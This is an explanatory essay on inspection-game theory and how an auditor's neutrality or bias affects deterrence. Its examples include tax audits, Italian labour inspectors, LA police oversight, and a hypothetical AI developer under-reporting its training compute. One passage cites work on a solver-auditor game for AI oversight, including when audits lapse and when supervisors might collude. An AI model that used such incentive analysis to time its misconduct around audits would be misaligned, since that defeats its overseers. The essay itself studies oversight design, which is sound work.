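# How an auditor's neutrality or bias affects deterrence, from tax returns to AI training runs

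## How audited reports deter cheating, and four meanings of neutrality

Many rules depend on people and organisations reporting on themselves. Taxpayers declare their income, companies publish accounts, factories state their emissions, and governments list their nuclear material. All of them can have reasons to misreport, so such rules usually come with an audit, in which someone other than the report's author compares it with evidence. An audit can expose a false report, and the prospect of one can deter people from writing false reports. Deterrence is often the more valuable effect, because an auditor checks only a fraction of reports but any report might be checked. How well audits deter depends on the auditor, including whether the auditor favours one side.

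Game theorists model these situations as inspection games, in which one party may break a rule and another, with limited time or money, decides when to inspect. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists applications including arms control, tax auditing, fare evasion and environmental pollution.

A company that develops large AI models might have to report every quarter on its training runs, the long computations in which a model learns from data. The developer, as the reporting party, states how many chips it used, for how long and for what purpose. An auditor compares the report with evidence, such as a sample of the training logs, and announces a finding. An enforcer, such as a regulator or a court, decides what consequences the finding has for the developer. The auditor and the enforcer are often separate bodies, so good auditing can fail to deter cheating if the enforcer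 ignores the findings.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose the developer gains G by leaving a large run out of its report, perhaps because it avoids a safety review that the run would have triggered. The auditor examines the report with probability a. If the report is false, the auditor recognises this on examination with probability d, the detection rate. If the report is honest, the auditor wrongly finds a violation on examination with probability f, the false-alarm rate. Any finding of a violation costs the developer L, which includes the fine, the forfeited gain and any lost business.

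An honest developer then expects to lose afL, the price of an occasional wrongful accusation. A dishonest one gains G and expects to lose adL. Honesty pays at least as well when −afL ≥ G − adL, which rearranges to

a(d − f)L ≥ G.

With G = 10 and L = 50 (in millions of dollars, say), a detection rate of 0.8 and no false alarms, the auditor must examine the report with probability 10/(0.8 × 50) = 0.25, or one quarterly report in four on average. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 raises the probability to 10/(0.7 × 50), about 0.29. False alarms weaken deterrence because a developer that may be penalized for a violation it never committed has less to lose by committing one. If (d − f)L is less than G, even auditing every report fails to deter cheating. With these values of G and L, that happens when d − f is below 0.2.

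Because the terms on the left are multiplied, halving any one of them weakens deterrence by the same amount. If the enforcer acts on only half of the auditor's findings, the expected loss falls to 25, and an auditor that raises no false alarms must then examine every second report. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply a compliance rule of this type to India's data protection law and hold that the probability of detection matters more than the size of the penalty. The condition alone doesn't imply that ranking, but it may still be right in practice, because statutes often cap fines and a firm cannot lose more than it owns. A government can then still raise the audit rate and the quality of the audit.

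If an auditor clears every report, d and f are both 0. If an auditor condemns every report, both are 1. In either case d − f is zero, and there is no deterrence however large the penalty or frequent the audits, because the developer's conduct has no effect on its chance of being condemned. The same is true if the auditor decides by tossing a coin, which makes d and f both 0.5.

Milder bias moves d and f together. Lenient bias, a tilt toward clearing the reporting party, lowers both; hostile bias, a tilt toward finding against it, raises both. If an auditor with rates of 0.8 and 0.1 becomes lenient and the rates fall to 0.4 and 0.05, the gap shrinks from 0.7 to 0.35 and the necessary audit rate doubles to about 0.57. If the auditor instead becomes hostile and the rates rise to 0.9 and 0.4, the gap is 0.5 and the necessary audit rate is 0.4, still higher than before the bias. But a tilt can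 also help. An auditor who has been demanding overwhelming proof may catch many more violations, with few extra false alarms, by relaxing the standard a little. A move from 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.95 and 0.15, for example, widens the gap to 0.8. In this model, bias affects deterrence only by changing the auditor's accuracy.

*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), a monograph written in support of nuclear safeguards, counts each false alarm as a loss to both the inspected operator and the inspectorate. *Inspector Leadership* (2009) likewise treats avoiding false alarms as a shared interest. Avenhaus and Krieger call an inspection system effective if compliance is the inspected party's equilibrium strategy, meaning that the party cannot do better by departing from it, and efficient if the system achieves this at minimum cost.

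In one of their small cases, an inspector can make one visit, on one of three possible dates, and an operator's profit from a violation grows with every period before discovery. The operator complies once the sanction exceeds 11/6 of the profit per period. Picking the three dates with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 is an equilibrium strategy for the inspector on either side of that threshold, so the inspector does not need to know whether the sanction exceeds it. This helps because outsiders seldom know what a violation is worth to the violator.

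### When the auditor can choose not to look

The deterrence condition treats the audit rate as something set directly, but usually an auditor decides whether to audit, and each audit takes effort. Let c = 2 be the effort an audit takes and V the value the auditor places on catching a violation, whether from a bonus, reputation or a sense of duty. Ignoring false alarms, if a share x of reports is false, an audit gives the auditor an average net benefit of xdV − c, and skipping it gives zero.

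No pair of fixed habits survives here. Against a developer who is always honest, audits waste money, so the auditor stops. Once the auditor stops, cheating is free, so the developer cheats. Then audits pay, the auditor returns, and the developer goes straight again. The chase comes to rest only in a mixed equilibrium, in which each side varies its conduct at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain from a change. The developer's rate has to make the auditor indifferent between looking and not looking, so xdV = c, and

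x = c/(dV).

The auditor's rate has to make the developer indifferent between honesty and cheating, which gives a = G/(dL), or 0.25 again.

If V is 20, the developer cheats in 2/(0.8 × 20) = 12.5% of its reports. If V is 80, the rate is about 3%. The auditor examines a quarter of the reports and recognises 80% of the false ones it examines, so it catches only a fifth of violations. At V = 20, this leaves 10% of all reports false and undetected. Below V = 2.5, the auditor's expected gain from an audit is less than the cost of 2 even if every report is false, since 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. The auditor therefore never audits, and the developer always gains by cheating.

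The formula for the cheating rate contains the auditor's cost, accuracy and motivation, but neither G nor L. Surprisingly for a theory of deterrence, this implies that a heavier penalty doesn't reduce cheating in the long run. If the enforcer doubles L to 100, cheating is no longer worthwhile at the old audit rate, so the developer stops. The auditor then finds nothing and cuts back until the audit rate falls to 12.5%, which is low enough to tempt the developer again. Cheating returns to its old level, also 12.5%, because at that level the expected benefit of an audit equals its cost. The heavier penalty therefore reduces spending on audits, but undetected violations rise slightly, from 10 to about 11 per hundred reports.

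Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, set out the same result for citizens and police. In their version, the crime rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for a successful one, and the inspection rate equals the gain from crime divided by the penalty. They trace the idea to George Tsebelis, who used it to illustrate what he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. A driver who asks "what is the probability of being caught?" commits this fallacy by treating the probability as fixed, when the police choose their actions in response to drivers. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) derives a corresponding result for AI oversight, using a game between a "solver" and an auditor. A larger penalty for the solver lowers the audit rate, while the auditor's payoffs determine the rate of good conduct.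 The paper also notes that later work has disputed how well the paradox holds under repeated play and with many players.

Ishikawa and Fontanari answer with a simulation in which finite groups of citizens and inspectors meet in random pairs and occasionally copy a more successful peer. In infinite populations, the rates of crime and inspection would cycle around the equilibrium forever. In finite ones, chance eventually produces a state that imitation cannot change, such as a population with no criminals left to copy. Crime is more likely to die out in this way when penalties are high or, surprisingly, only just above the gain from crime than when they are intermediate. When inspectors are extremely rare, the penalty stops mattering and the outcome depends on how common crime was at the start, with initially rare crime eventually taking over. These results suggest that the paradox depends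 on the assumption that both sides settle into equilibrium. They offer a regulator limited comfort, though, because a real developer can think of cheating without a peer to imitate, so a population without cheats would not stay that way.

### Binding the auditor in advance

The auditor's freedom to stop auditing is why 12.5% of reports are false. An auditor can give up that freedom by announcing an audit rate and committing to it, even when an audit seems not worth its cost. Von Stengel proves that the best rate to announce is the mixed-equilibrium rate, and that the inspected party then always complies, an observation that goes back to a 1966 paper by Michael Maschler. At 25%, our developer does equally well by cheating or reporting honestly, and even a slightly higher rate makes honesty strictly better. At 26%, the developer always reports honestly, so the auditor spends an average of 0.52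 per report and finds no false ones.

Heavier penalties become useful again when the auditor commits to an audit rate in advance. With the penalty L raised to 100, an announced rate just over 12.5% is enough to stop all cheating, which halves the auditing needed for full compliance. The paradox arises only when auditors decide afresh each time whether to audit.

Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, argue that leadership of this kind applies naturally to inspections. Part of the reason, according to von Stengel, is that an inspector can publish a schedule, whereas a party under a legal duty can hardly announce that it will break the rule. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, argue that announcing the procedure in advance leads to compliance under reasonable assumptions, even if the inspector sometimes makes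 mistakes such as false alarms.

Making the announcement believable is difficult because a deterred developer produces a long run of clean findings, and eventually a budget office asks what the audits are for. Maschler's solution was a roulette wheel, meaning a random draw that outsiders can verify and that decides whether to audit. A statute can also fix the audit rate, or a government can give the job to someone who gains personally from findings, as when a tax authority rewards its inspectors for violations. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* notes that rewarding a supervisor separately in this way can restore commitment but also makes collusion possible.

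Where no such device exists, auditors have reason to check only if some people cheat. *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) models a sender who makes a claim and a receiver who can check, at a cost, whether it is a lie. The receiver cannot commit to checking and would not bear the cost of checking a sender who never lies, so lie detection helps the receiver only if the sender sometimes lies. In the receiver's best equilibrium, the information from checks is worth exactly what the checks cost, and the entire net benefit comes from lies deterred by the possibility of a check. On this account, an audit office that measures its value by the violations it finds leaves out the benefit of deterrence.

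Even if the developer believes the auditor's commitment, deterrence ends once the auditor has used up its audits. Suppose the auditor can do only one audit a year, the developer files a report each quarter and knows whether the audit has happened yet, and an audit always detects cheating. With the same gain and loss as before, von Stengel's formulas give the probability of an audit, if none has happened yet, as 1/8 in the first quarter, 1/7 in the second, 1/6 in the third and 1 in the fourth. The developer complies through the quarter of the audit and then cheats in every remaining quarter, for an average of 0.75 violations a year. An auditor who decides independently each quarter, with a fixed probability of auditing, avoids these periods without deterrence but cannot guarantee doing only one audit a year.

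### Silence and the unravelling argument

A reporting party can also mislead by leaving things out. Suppose the developer can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Its report is then a verifiable disclosure, meaning it comes with evidence someone else can check. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that withholding evidence can be self-defeating. As *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises the result, a sender who can prove any true claim discloses all the evidence in equilibrium.

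Economists call this reasoning unravelling because it goes in steps. Suppose the quality of developers' safety testing is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each developer wants the reader of its report to think its quality is high. A reader who sees no evidence might first assume the average, 50, so every developer above 50 gains by disclosing. The developers who stay silent are now between 0 and 50, so the reader lowers the assumption to 25, and every developer above 25 discloses. The assumption then falls to 12.5 and 6.25, and after a few more rounds the reader takes silence to mean a quality close to zero, which leaves only a developer at the very bottom with nothing to gain by disclosing.

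The process depends on adverse inference, which means the reader takes missing evidence as a sign that the evidence is unfavourable. Suppose a rule forbids this and requires the auditor to score a silent developer at 50, on the ground that missing evidence proves nothing either way. Developers above 50 still disclose, but those below 50 stay silent, so the process stops after its first step. The silent half then receives a score of 50, although its true average is 25.

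Full disclosure depends on conditions that often fail. Disclosure may be costly, because verifying evidence takes money or because competitors will read it. If disclosing costs the equivalent of 5 points, developers below 10 stay silent. The silent group then averages 5, which is also what a developer at 10 would have left after disclosing. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that a cost need not produce any silence, although textbooks often infer that it must. When very bad outcomes are common enough, silence looks so bad that everyone discloses despite the cost.

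Doubt about whether evidence exists does more damage. If some parties have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none, a party with bad evidence can pass for one of them. Suppose that a quarter of developers have no usable logs, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their testing. The reader must then give silent developers some benefit of the doubt, and every developer below 33 can stay silent. Even if only one developer in a hundred lacks logs, those below 9 stay silent. A legal duty to keep records helps because developers can no longer use missing logs as an excuse.

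Bertomeu and colleagues treat costly disclosure and doubtful evidence as special cases of one friction, a cost of disclosing that varies between parties and that outsiders can only guess at. They fit the model to companies' forecasts of their own earnings and estimate that this cost is high on average and differs widely between firms. The forecasts include a lot of bad news, which the standard models would rule out because they lack this variation. Parties evidently disclose for a mix of reasons, so silence is weaker evidence in practice than in the pure argument.

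*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) points out that full disclosure also depends on a reader whose action changes with every small improvement in belief. An enforcer who can only grant or refuse a licence can't respond that way. If developers' average quality is 50 and the licence requires an expected quality of 40, they all pass when they all stay silent, so none has a reason to disclose.

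Adverse inference also requires the reader to notice that something is missing. It works on a blank line in a form, but not on undeclared compute (chips or computing work that the developer leaves out of its report altogether) if the auditor doesn't know the chips exist. To find undeclared compute, the auditor needs a way to look for it, and the deterrence condition applies again.

### Four meanings of neutrality

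People who ask for a neutral auditor may mean any of four things, and each affects a different part of these models.

An auditor may have *no stake in the finding*, gaining nothing from either detecting or missing a violation. This removes a motive to accuse falsely and a motive to look away, both of which narrow the gap d − f. Taken literally, however, having no stake also sets V to zero, and an auditor with V below 2.5 never audits. The commitment to audit then has to come from someone else.

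Neutrality can also mean a *neutral starting belief*, under which the auditor presumes neither honesty nor dishonesty. With V = 20, an audit is worthwhile only if the auditor thinks at least 12.5% of reports are false, so a neutral auditor keeps auditing where one who firmly presumed honesty would stop. Sadakane and Tam similarly find that lie detection stops working when a sender's reputation is so good that checking isn't worthwhile. But a neutral starting belief can lead the auditor to overestimate the strength of an accusation. When one report in eight is false, d = 0.8 and f = 0.1, an accusation is correct about 53% of the time. An auditor who started from even odds would estimate 89% and press accusations harder than the facts justify.

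*Equal treatment* means the same scrutiny for every party or report, whatever the auditor suspects. Suppose one developer would gain 10 from cheating and another would gain 20, with L at 50, d at 0.8 and no false alarms. Deterring the first takes an audit rate of 0.25, and deterring the second takes 0.5. If the budget allows an average rate of 0.375, an auditor who can set different rates deters both, but one who must treat them alike deters only the first. Equal treatment is useful when suspicion is a poor guide, or when an auditor with discretion would use it to spare a friend.

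The last meaning is *neutral reporting*, in which the auditor states facts without assigning blame or drawing conclusions from what the reporting party withholds. If the enforcer also draws no conclusions, this is the rule that scores silence at 50, and the worst half benefit by staying silent. If the enforcer is free to draw them, neutral reporting may weaken deterrence only slightly, and the enforcer may trust the auditor's facts more because they come without a verdict. How much the auditor reveals can also matter. Sadakane and Tam compare a check that shows only whether a claim is a lie with an equally costly one that reveals the truth, and find that the first is better for the receiver. If the check reveals the truth, a liar who is caught ends up no worse off than if he had been honest, so he may as well lie. If it shows only that he lied, the receiver can assume something worse than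 the truth. This result applies to senders whose only punishment is the receiver's low opinion, and it may not carry over to cases where an enforcer adds a fine.

Independence is the absence of financial, organisational or personal ties between the auditor and the reporting party, and an auditor can have it without being neutral in any of the four senses. An inspector whom the state pays on commission may have no connection with the developer but still have a large stake in finding against it. Conversely, an auditor employed by the developer gives every report equal treatment if a public draw selects which report she audits. Independence and neutrality tend to occur together, because a tie to the reporting party usually gives the auditor a stake in clearing it. Outsiders can check for ties by reading contracts and share registers, which is far easier than checking what an auditor presumes,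 so independence is easier than neutrality to write into a rule.

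## Tax inspectors rewarded for finding violations

In the inspection game, an auditor with no stake in the finding never audits unless someone else commits it to auditing. A tax authority that cares only about general welfare is in much the same position. It gains little from a fine, which just moves money from a citizen to the treasury, while an audit takes up the inspector's and the taxpayer's time. Once the authority expects honest returns, it would rather cancel the audits it promised, and taxpayers can foresee this.

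A court would find it hard to hold the authority to its promise, for two reasons given in *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017). The best audit policies are usually random, so outsiders can hardly tell whether the authority kept to the odds it announced. They may also be unable to see whether it put any effort into the audits it carried out.

### Handing the audits to a manager

One remedy when a government cannot fully commit to an audit policy is to delegate the decision to someone with different preferences. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, study a utilitarian government, which maximises its citizens' total wellbeing. It can commit to the broad totals of its audit policy, because the public can verify them, but not to how it divides the audit budget among taxpayers, because no public record shows this. They compare this government's results with the full-commitment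 solution, the best it could do if it could bind itself to every detail.

The government falls short of that solution if it keeps control of the audits and commits only to the totals, but reaches it by handing control to a manager whose pay depends only on those same totals. This is surprising because the manager's contract uses no information that the government couldn't have used itself.

Suppose, for example, that 500 shops and 500 factories file returns. Evasion gains a taxpayer 10, but an audit always exposes it, which costs the taxpayer 50. Deterring evasion then requires auditing 20% of each group, or 100 shops and 100 factories. At 2 per audit, this costs the government 400. Parliament can check that the government spent 400, but not which taxpayers the inspectors visited.

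A government that keeps control must use all of the 400. An audit disrupts a small shop more than a factory with its own bookkeepers. If the government expects honest returns from everyone, it therefore does the least harm by sending all the inspectors to the factories. The inspectors then audit 40% of factories and no shops. Shopkeepers predict this before they file, so they evade their taxes.

Now suppose a manager decides where the inspectors go, under a contract that pays him for spending exactly 400 and adds a small share of all fines. The disruption to shopkeepers doesn't affect his pay. If all returns are honest, there are no fines wherever the inspectors go, so he loses nothing by following the plan of 100 audits in each group. If he neglected the shops, shopkeepers would start to evade, and he would audit them again to earn his share of the fines. Taxpayers who understand his contract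 expect him to follow the plan, so they report honestly. The contract gives the manager a stake in finding violations, but he earns nothing from that stake as long as the scheme works.

The government's concern for welfare undermined its promise to audit, and the manager is useful because he lacks that concern. The result also depends on the government's ability to make other promises. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, notes that Melumad and Mookherjee let the government commit to the payments that follow an inspection, and that their taxpayers cannot leave the scheme afterwards. The contract with the manager also has to hold. Once the returns are in, a minister could offer him his full pay to send the inspectors home, which would save the cost of the audits and leave the manager no worse off. If taxpayers suspect that such a deal is possible, delegation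 adds little credibility to the government's promise.

### What Italian labour inspectors pursued

A manager who runs the whole audit programme can affect its totals, so a contract can base his reward on them. Most tax offices, however, divide the work among many inspectors, none of whom noticeably affects the totals. Di Porto, Persico and Sahuguet (2012), in *Decentralized Deterrence, with an Application to Labor Tax Auditing*, ask what these inspectors are trying to achieve.

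The analysis starts from a known result about the audit rule that raises the most revenue. The tax office picks a threshold, T. Inspectors ignore every return that declares T or more, and they check returns below T so often that no firm gains by cheating in that range. Firms with income above T can still cheat, but they do it by declaring exactly T, so inspectors who follow the rule never catch anyone. If the office pays inspectors for the evasion they uncover, they will abandon the rule and audit firms that declare T or more. If it pays them nothing extra, and audits take effort, they will not audit at all.

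Di Porto and colleagues study real inspectors using records from INPS, the Italian social security institute. INPS collects labour taxes, which come to about 40% of gross pay for most workers. An employer caught underreporting owes the missing amount plus 33%. The records cover all 474,645 INPS audits from 2000 to 2005 outside agriculture and self-employment. Di Porto and colleagues keep the 176,230 that INPS started at its own discretion.

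They infer the inspectors' aim from the results of these audits. An inspector who wants to catch as many cheats as possible will spend more time on building sites if builders are easier to catch than shopkeepers. Builders then cheat less and shopkeepers cheat more, until an audit is equally likely to find cheating in either trade. If he wanted to recover as much money as possible, he would instead shift his time until the average amount recovered per audit was the same in both trades. The measure that is equal across different kinds of firm is therefore a clue to what the inspectors are maximising. The method requires no information about inspectors' pay or about firms that escaped audit.

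Among firms declaring ten employees or fewer, which make up roughly 90% of the sample, the evidence broadly fits the theory that inspectors try to maximise the number of violations they find. Industry and the declared number of employees explain only about 1% of the variation in whether an audit succeeds. The amount recovered rises with the number of employees in most industries, which would not happen if inspectors were trying to maximise the money recovered. Success rates differ between regions, but this is consistent with the theory because inspectors can't move their audits to another region.

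The data fit this account only loosely in places. The low share of explained variation is weak evidence of equal success rates, because the outcome of a single audit is hard to predict. Industry and size together have a statistically detectable effect, and the success rate for small transport firms was about 26 percentage points higher than for firms in energy, water and gas. Audits succeeded in 40% of small firms and 54% of larger ones, so inspectors could apparently have caught more cheats by shifting audits from small firms to larger ones. They might not have done so because audits of larger firms are longer and more complicated. But the extra success was concentrated in certain industries, especially finance and insurance, and did not rise steadily with size. Di Porto and colleagues claim only weak support for their account among larger firms.

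INPS paid its inspectors a fixed wage plus a premium that depended on the unpaid taxes recovered in their region, rather than paying them per detection. It had never withheld the premium from any region. If the inspectors were maximising detections, they must have had another reason, perhaps promotions or the guidelines that management sent them.

Inspectors who maximise detections do not maximise deterrence, because each one takes firms' behaviour as given. When an inspector picks a firm to audit, he considers the chance of catching that firm, but not how his choice affects all the firms that might cheat next year. That effect is tiny for one inspector but large for all of them together. Paying each inspector in proportion to the revenue he recovers has the same flaw, even though it seems to match the office's goal. It can also do more harm, because inspectors then favour large firms, where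 they can recover more, and deter small firms too little. Di Porto and colleagues work through a case in which firms' incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the tax rate is 50%, the fine is 50% of the hidden income, half of all firms are always honest, and inspectors can audit one firm in ten. Total revenue is 0.174 per firm if inspectors maximise the money they recover, and 0.179 if they maximise the number of cheats they catch, which is about 3% more from the same number of audits.

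Di Porto and colleagues fitted their model to the Italian data and estimate that switching to the threshold rule would raise revenue by only about 5%. The gain is small because compliance was already high. They estimate that 62% of the smallest firms were honest and that the rest declared about 83% of what they should have.

That level of honesty is hard to explain by deterrence. INPS audited only about 2% of the smallest firms each year, so a firm that hid €100 of tax could expect to lose about €2.70 a year to audits, far too little to satisfy the deterrence condition. The official fine was a third of the amount hidden, but to make the model fit, Di Porto and colleagues have to assume that firms regard being caught as costing more than six times that amount. They suggest unmeasured legal or psychological costs as the reason. This assumption also makes the 5% estimate less certain, because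 a model that needs so much fear of detection may misjudge how firms would respond to a different pattern of audits.

### When successful deterrence costs the inspector money

Each Italian inspector was too minor to influence how much evasion there was. An inspector who covers a whole territory alone can influence it, as can the head of an agency funded by its findings. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2014) analyses an inspector of this kind, who sets the probability of catching each offender and earns a reward that depends on the number caught. Potential offenders know the probability. The inspector's employer sees only the number of detections, not how hard the inspector worked or how many people offended.

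In a simple example, 100 people could commit an offence, their gains from it are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the fine is 1. If the inspector catches 20% of offenders, the expected fine is 0.2, so the 80 people who would gain more than that offend, and he catches 16. If he catches 80% of offenders, only 20 people offend, and he again catches 16. The employer sees 16 detections either way and pays the same reward, so the inspector chooses lax inspection, which takes less effort.

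Detections peak at 25, when he catches half of all offenders and half of the people offend. Beyond that point, better inspection deters so many people that detections fall. For any catch rate above 50%, there is a rate below 50% that produces the same number of detections with less effort. So no reward based on detections, however large, will get him past 50%, and at least half of the people will offend.

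Doubling the fine to 2 doesn't reduce offending here. Detections then peak when the inspector catches only a quarter of offenders, and half of the people still offend. Buechel and Muehlheusser find that a heavier fine can even increase offending when gains are distributed differently.

In the inspection game, by contrast, a larger reward for catching violations reduces cheating, because the inspector takes the amount of cheating as given. Here the inspector commits to an inspection probability and potential offenders respond to it, so he takes into account that deterring them reduces his income. Commitment made a disinterested auditor effective, but it lets an inspector on commission inspect rarely enough that people keep offending.

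Some inspectors also want crime to be low for its own sake. Buechel and Muehlheusser add this motive and find that rewards can then backfire. In one numerical version of their model, an inspector who strongly dislikes crime catches 80% of offenders without any reward, and 20 people in 100 offend. When his employer introduces a moderate payment per detection, he lowers the rate to 65%. The number of offenders rises to 35, and detections rise from 16 to about 23, which looks like success to the employer. With the same payment, an inspector who cares little about crime raises his rate from 20% to 35%, as intended. An employer who doesn't know which kind of inspector she has hired can't tell from the detections whether the payment is reducing crime.

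Buechel and Muehlheusser doubt how far their argument applies to tax evasion, because a tax authority can see more than the employer in their argument, including the returns and the revenue as well as the number of cheats caught. The argument is also weak for one inspector among hundreds, who would bear the cost of inspecting less while his colleagues shared the benefit of the extra evasion. It is more worrying for whole agencies that depend on fines for their budgets.

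### When inspectors should be hostile

An authority can also give inspectors a stake without using money, by choosing them for their temperament. In *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2004), a draft of an article published in 2007, the economist Canice Prendergast asks whether officials should be sympathetic or hostile to the people they deal with, whom he calls clients. He concludes that some bias is usually better than none, and that the best direction depends on whether clients want the official to be accurate.

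In the model, an official makes a yes-or-no decision about a client, such as whether to grant a benefit or impose a penalty. Effort makes the official more likely to decide correctly, but she finds it burdensome and her superior can't observe it. Her pay depends little on how well she decides, so her motivation has to come from her feelings about the client. A sympathetic official works harder if accurate decisions help clients, and a hostile one works harder if they hurt clients.

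A sympathetic doctor takes more care in judging whether a patient needs heart surgery, because the patient wants it only if he needs it and so benefits from accuracy. But greater accuracy can leave taxpayers worse off on average. Suppose half of them cheat, an honest taxpayer gains 2 when an inspector correctly leaves her alone, and a cheat loses 10 when an inspector correctly assesses him. If the inspector's accuracy rises by 10 percentage points, honest taxpayers gain 0.2 each on average and cheats lose 1 each, so the average taxpayer is 0.4 worse off. A sympathetic inspector therefore prefers not to look too closely, while a hostile one has a reason to be thorough.

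Complaints strengthen the case for hostile officials. People complain about errors that hurt them but not about errors in their favour, just as a customer points out too little change but not too much. If guilty and innocent drivers are equally keen to avoid a fine, then without complaints, drivers as a group would be indifferent to how accurate the police are. When innocent drivers can get wrongful fines overturned, errors do them little harm, while guilty drivers still benefit from mistakes. Drivers as a group then prefer careless officers, so an officer needs some hostility towards drivers to be careful. Medical tests are a mixed case, because patients want them more when they are ill but often want them anyway. Whether a sympathetic official is better in that case depends on how much more valuable the test is to those who need it, how well patients can spot errors against them, and how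 easily someone can correct those errors.

Prendergast's result seems to conflict with the finding that hostile bias usually weakens deterrence by raising false alarms. In his model, the official's superior can see the information she has gathered, so she can't distort the result. Hostility only makes her investigate harder, which widens the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. A real tax inspector often has to judge for himself what a missing receipt means, and hostility can then lead to wrongful accusations. The argument for hostile inspectors is therefore strongest where someone else can review the evidence.

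Finding inspectors with the right bias is also difficult. Prendergast shows that if an authority cannot observe applicants' attitudes, and those attitudes differ widely enough, the job attracts the people the authority most wants and those it least wants, while moderates stay away. A tax office would then employ zealous enforcers alongside inspectors who sympathise with evaders. Stronger financial incentives may make this worse by attracting people who care only about the pay.

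### Fear of investigation in the Los Angeles police

Inspectors also respond to the threat of being investigated themselves. Prendergast (2001), in *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, argued that police officers in Los Angeles had reacted to stricter oversight by doing less to fight crime. He later called that work preliminary, for lack of data, and returned to the question in *Drive and Wave* (2021), named after the officers' phrase for driving past trouble instead of dealing with it.

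The stricter oversight followed a scandal over crimes by an anti-gang squad in the city's Rampart district. From 1998, every complaint against an officer led to an investigation. Complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 9,244 in 2000. Sixty officers were removed from the force in 1998, up from an average of 13 a year. Investigations took almost nine months on average in 1999, and an officer could not get a promotion or transfer while one was open. In a survey that year, 80% of officers said they feared punishment for an honest mistake.

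In November 2002 the department reversed course because the backlog of complaints had become unmanageable. It allowed commanding officers to dismiss complaints they thought frivolous. The department upheld 3,256 complaints in the first half of 2002 and 916 in the first half of 2006.

Arrests showed the reverse pattern. The number of arrests per crime fell by 40% between 1998 and 2002 and returned to its original level by 2006. For the most serious categories of crime, it fell by 29% and regained about half of the loss. Drug arrests fell by 44%, which fits the theory, because drug offences have no victim to call the police and officers can easily ignore them.

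Prendergast argues that the complaints system responded to only one kind of error. A suspect knows when an officer has used force and can complain about it, sometimes falsely. A victim of crime rarely knows whether the police investigated properly. Even in 2005, only nine of the 71 complaints of neglect of duty upheld in one quarter concerned a failure to investigate. An officer could avoid trouble by avoiding suspects, and almost nobody would notice. In terms of the deterrence condition, honest effort had a high false-alarm rate and idleness had a detection rate close to zero.

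Arrests might also have fallen because crime, the drug trade or the policy of local prosecutors changed across the region. Prendergast tests this by looking at the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, which polices neighbouring areas and did not change its complaints system. Its arrest rate barely changed, including at nine stations whose territory lies within areas that the city's police patrol. Arrests inside the city by other agencies, such as the highway patrol, showed no similar fall. These comparisons make a regional cause unlikely.

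They do less to rule out causes specific to the city's police. After a scandal, witnesses may stop cooperating with the force that caused it, which would reduce its arrests without affecting the sheriff's. Prendergast's best answer is the recovery after 2002. The department did not publicise the new complaints rule, so the public could hardly have responded to it. But William Bratton became chief of police in October 2002, weeks before the new rule, and a new chief with different priorities could account for part of the recovery.

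A federal agreement that imposed more paperwork on officers is a less likely explanation for the fall in arrests. It took effect in June 2001, when arrests had already been falling for some time, and arrests recovered while it was still in force. Dismissals directly explain little of the fall, since the department fired 113 of its roughly 10,000 officers in two years, though others resigned. A longer trend is harder to rule out, because the arrest data begin only in 1997, too late to tell whether the decline started before the reform.

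Another possibility is that the missing arrests were ones the police should never have made. The scandal led courts to overturn more than 100 convictions, and a force that gives up illegal methods will arrest fewer people. Prendergast's model includes this case, in which an officer who stops using excessive force makes fewer arrests and society is better off. But arrest rates fell at 17 of the city's 18 police stations, which is evidence against this being the full explanation. Homicides are further evidence against it, since they rose by 49% in the city between 1998 and 2002 while staying level in the sheriff's territory, then fell by 30% in the next three years. Prendergast attaches caveats to that comparison because the two areas' homicide trends already differed before the reform. When oversight loosened, officers' use of force rose by 35% relative to crime along with the arrests, so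 some of the renewed police activity may have been abuse.

Fear of investigation probably reduced effort in Los Angeles, but how much of the 40% represents lost police work is uncertain. A tax office runs a similar risk if it investigates its inspectors only when taxpayers complain, because a wrongly accused shopkeeper will complain but an evader whose return was left unopened won't. Prendergast suggests correcting the imbalance by checking a random sample of unsolved cases. A tax office could do the same by re-examining some of the returns its inspectors passed.

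### Binding rules and a go-between

An authority could also try to make audits credible without giving the auditor a stake. The most direct way is a binding rule, which can set either when the authority will inspect or what happens after an inspection and without one. Ahmadzadeh compares these two kinds of rule, using the example of a regulator that sets emission limits for firms.

Each firm in his model knows the strictest limit under which it is willing to operate, but the regulator doesn't. The regulator wants to set exactly that limit, while every firm wants a looser one and so has a reason to exaggerate its needs. Inspecting a firm reveals this limit but is costly. There are no fines, and a firm can always reject the limit it is given and close, which leaves both sides with nothing.

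A regulator that can commit only to the limits can set them so that it will want to inspect. For example, a power plant may claim to need a loose limit. Under the rule, if the regulator doesn't inspect, the plant receives a limit so strict that it will close. The regulator would then lose the benefit of having the plant, so it prefers to pay for the inspection, even though it hasn't promised to inspect and gets no reward for finding a lie. Ahmadzadeh proves that this approach works as well for the regulator as full commitment would, as long as its policy is to inspect each type of firm either always or never.

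A regulator that can commit only to inspections does no better than one that can also commit to limits, and sometimes does worse. It can't credibly threaten a limit it would later regret, so after each inspection it sets whichever limit then suits it best. This causes difficulty with the dirtiest firms, which it would prefer to turn away without paying to inspect them. To make a refusal believable, it has to inspect some of these firms, so that only the very dirtiest remain in the group it turns away. If no firm is dirty enough to be worth turning away, both regulators get the same result.

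The regulator can do better still by inspecting some firms at random and rewarding those that told the truth with a looser limit. This works only if it can make both kinds of promise, because a regulator free to choose after an inspection would withhold the reward.

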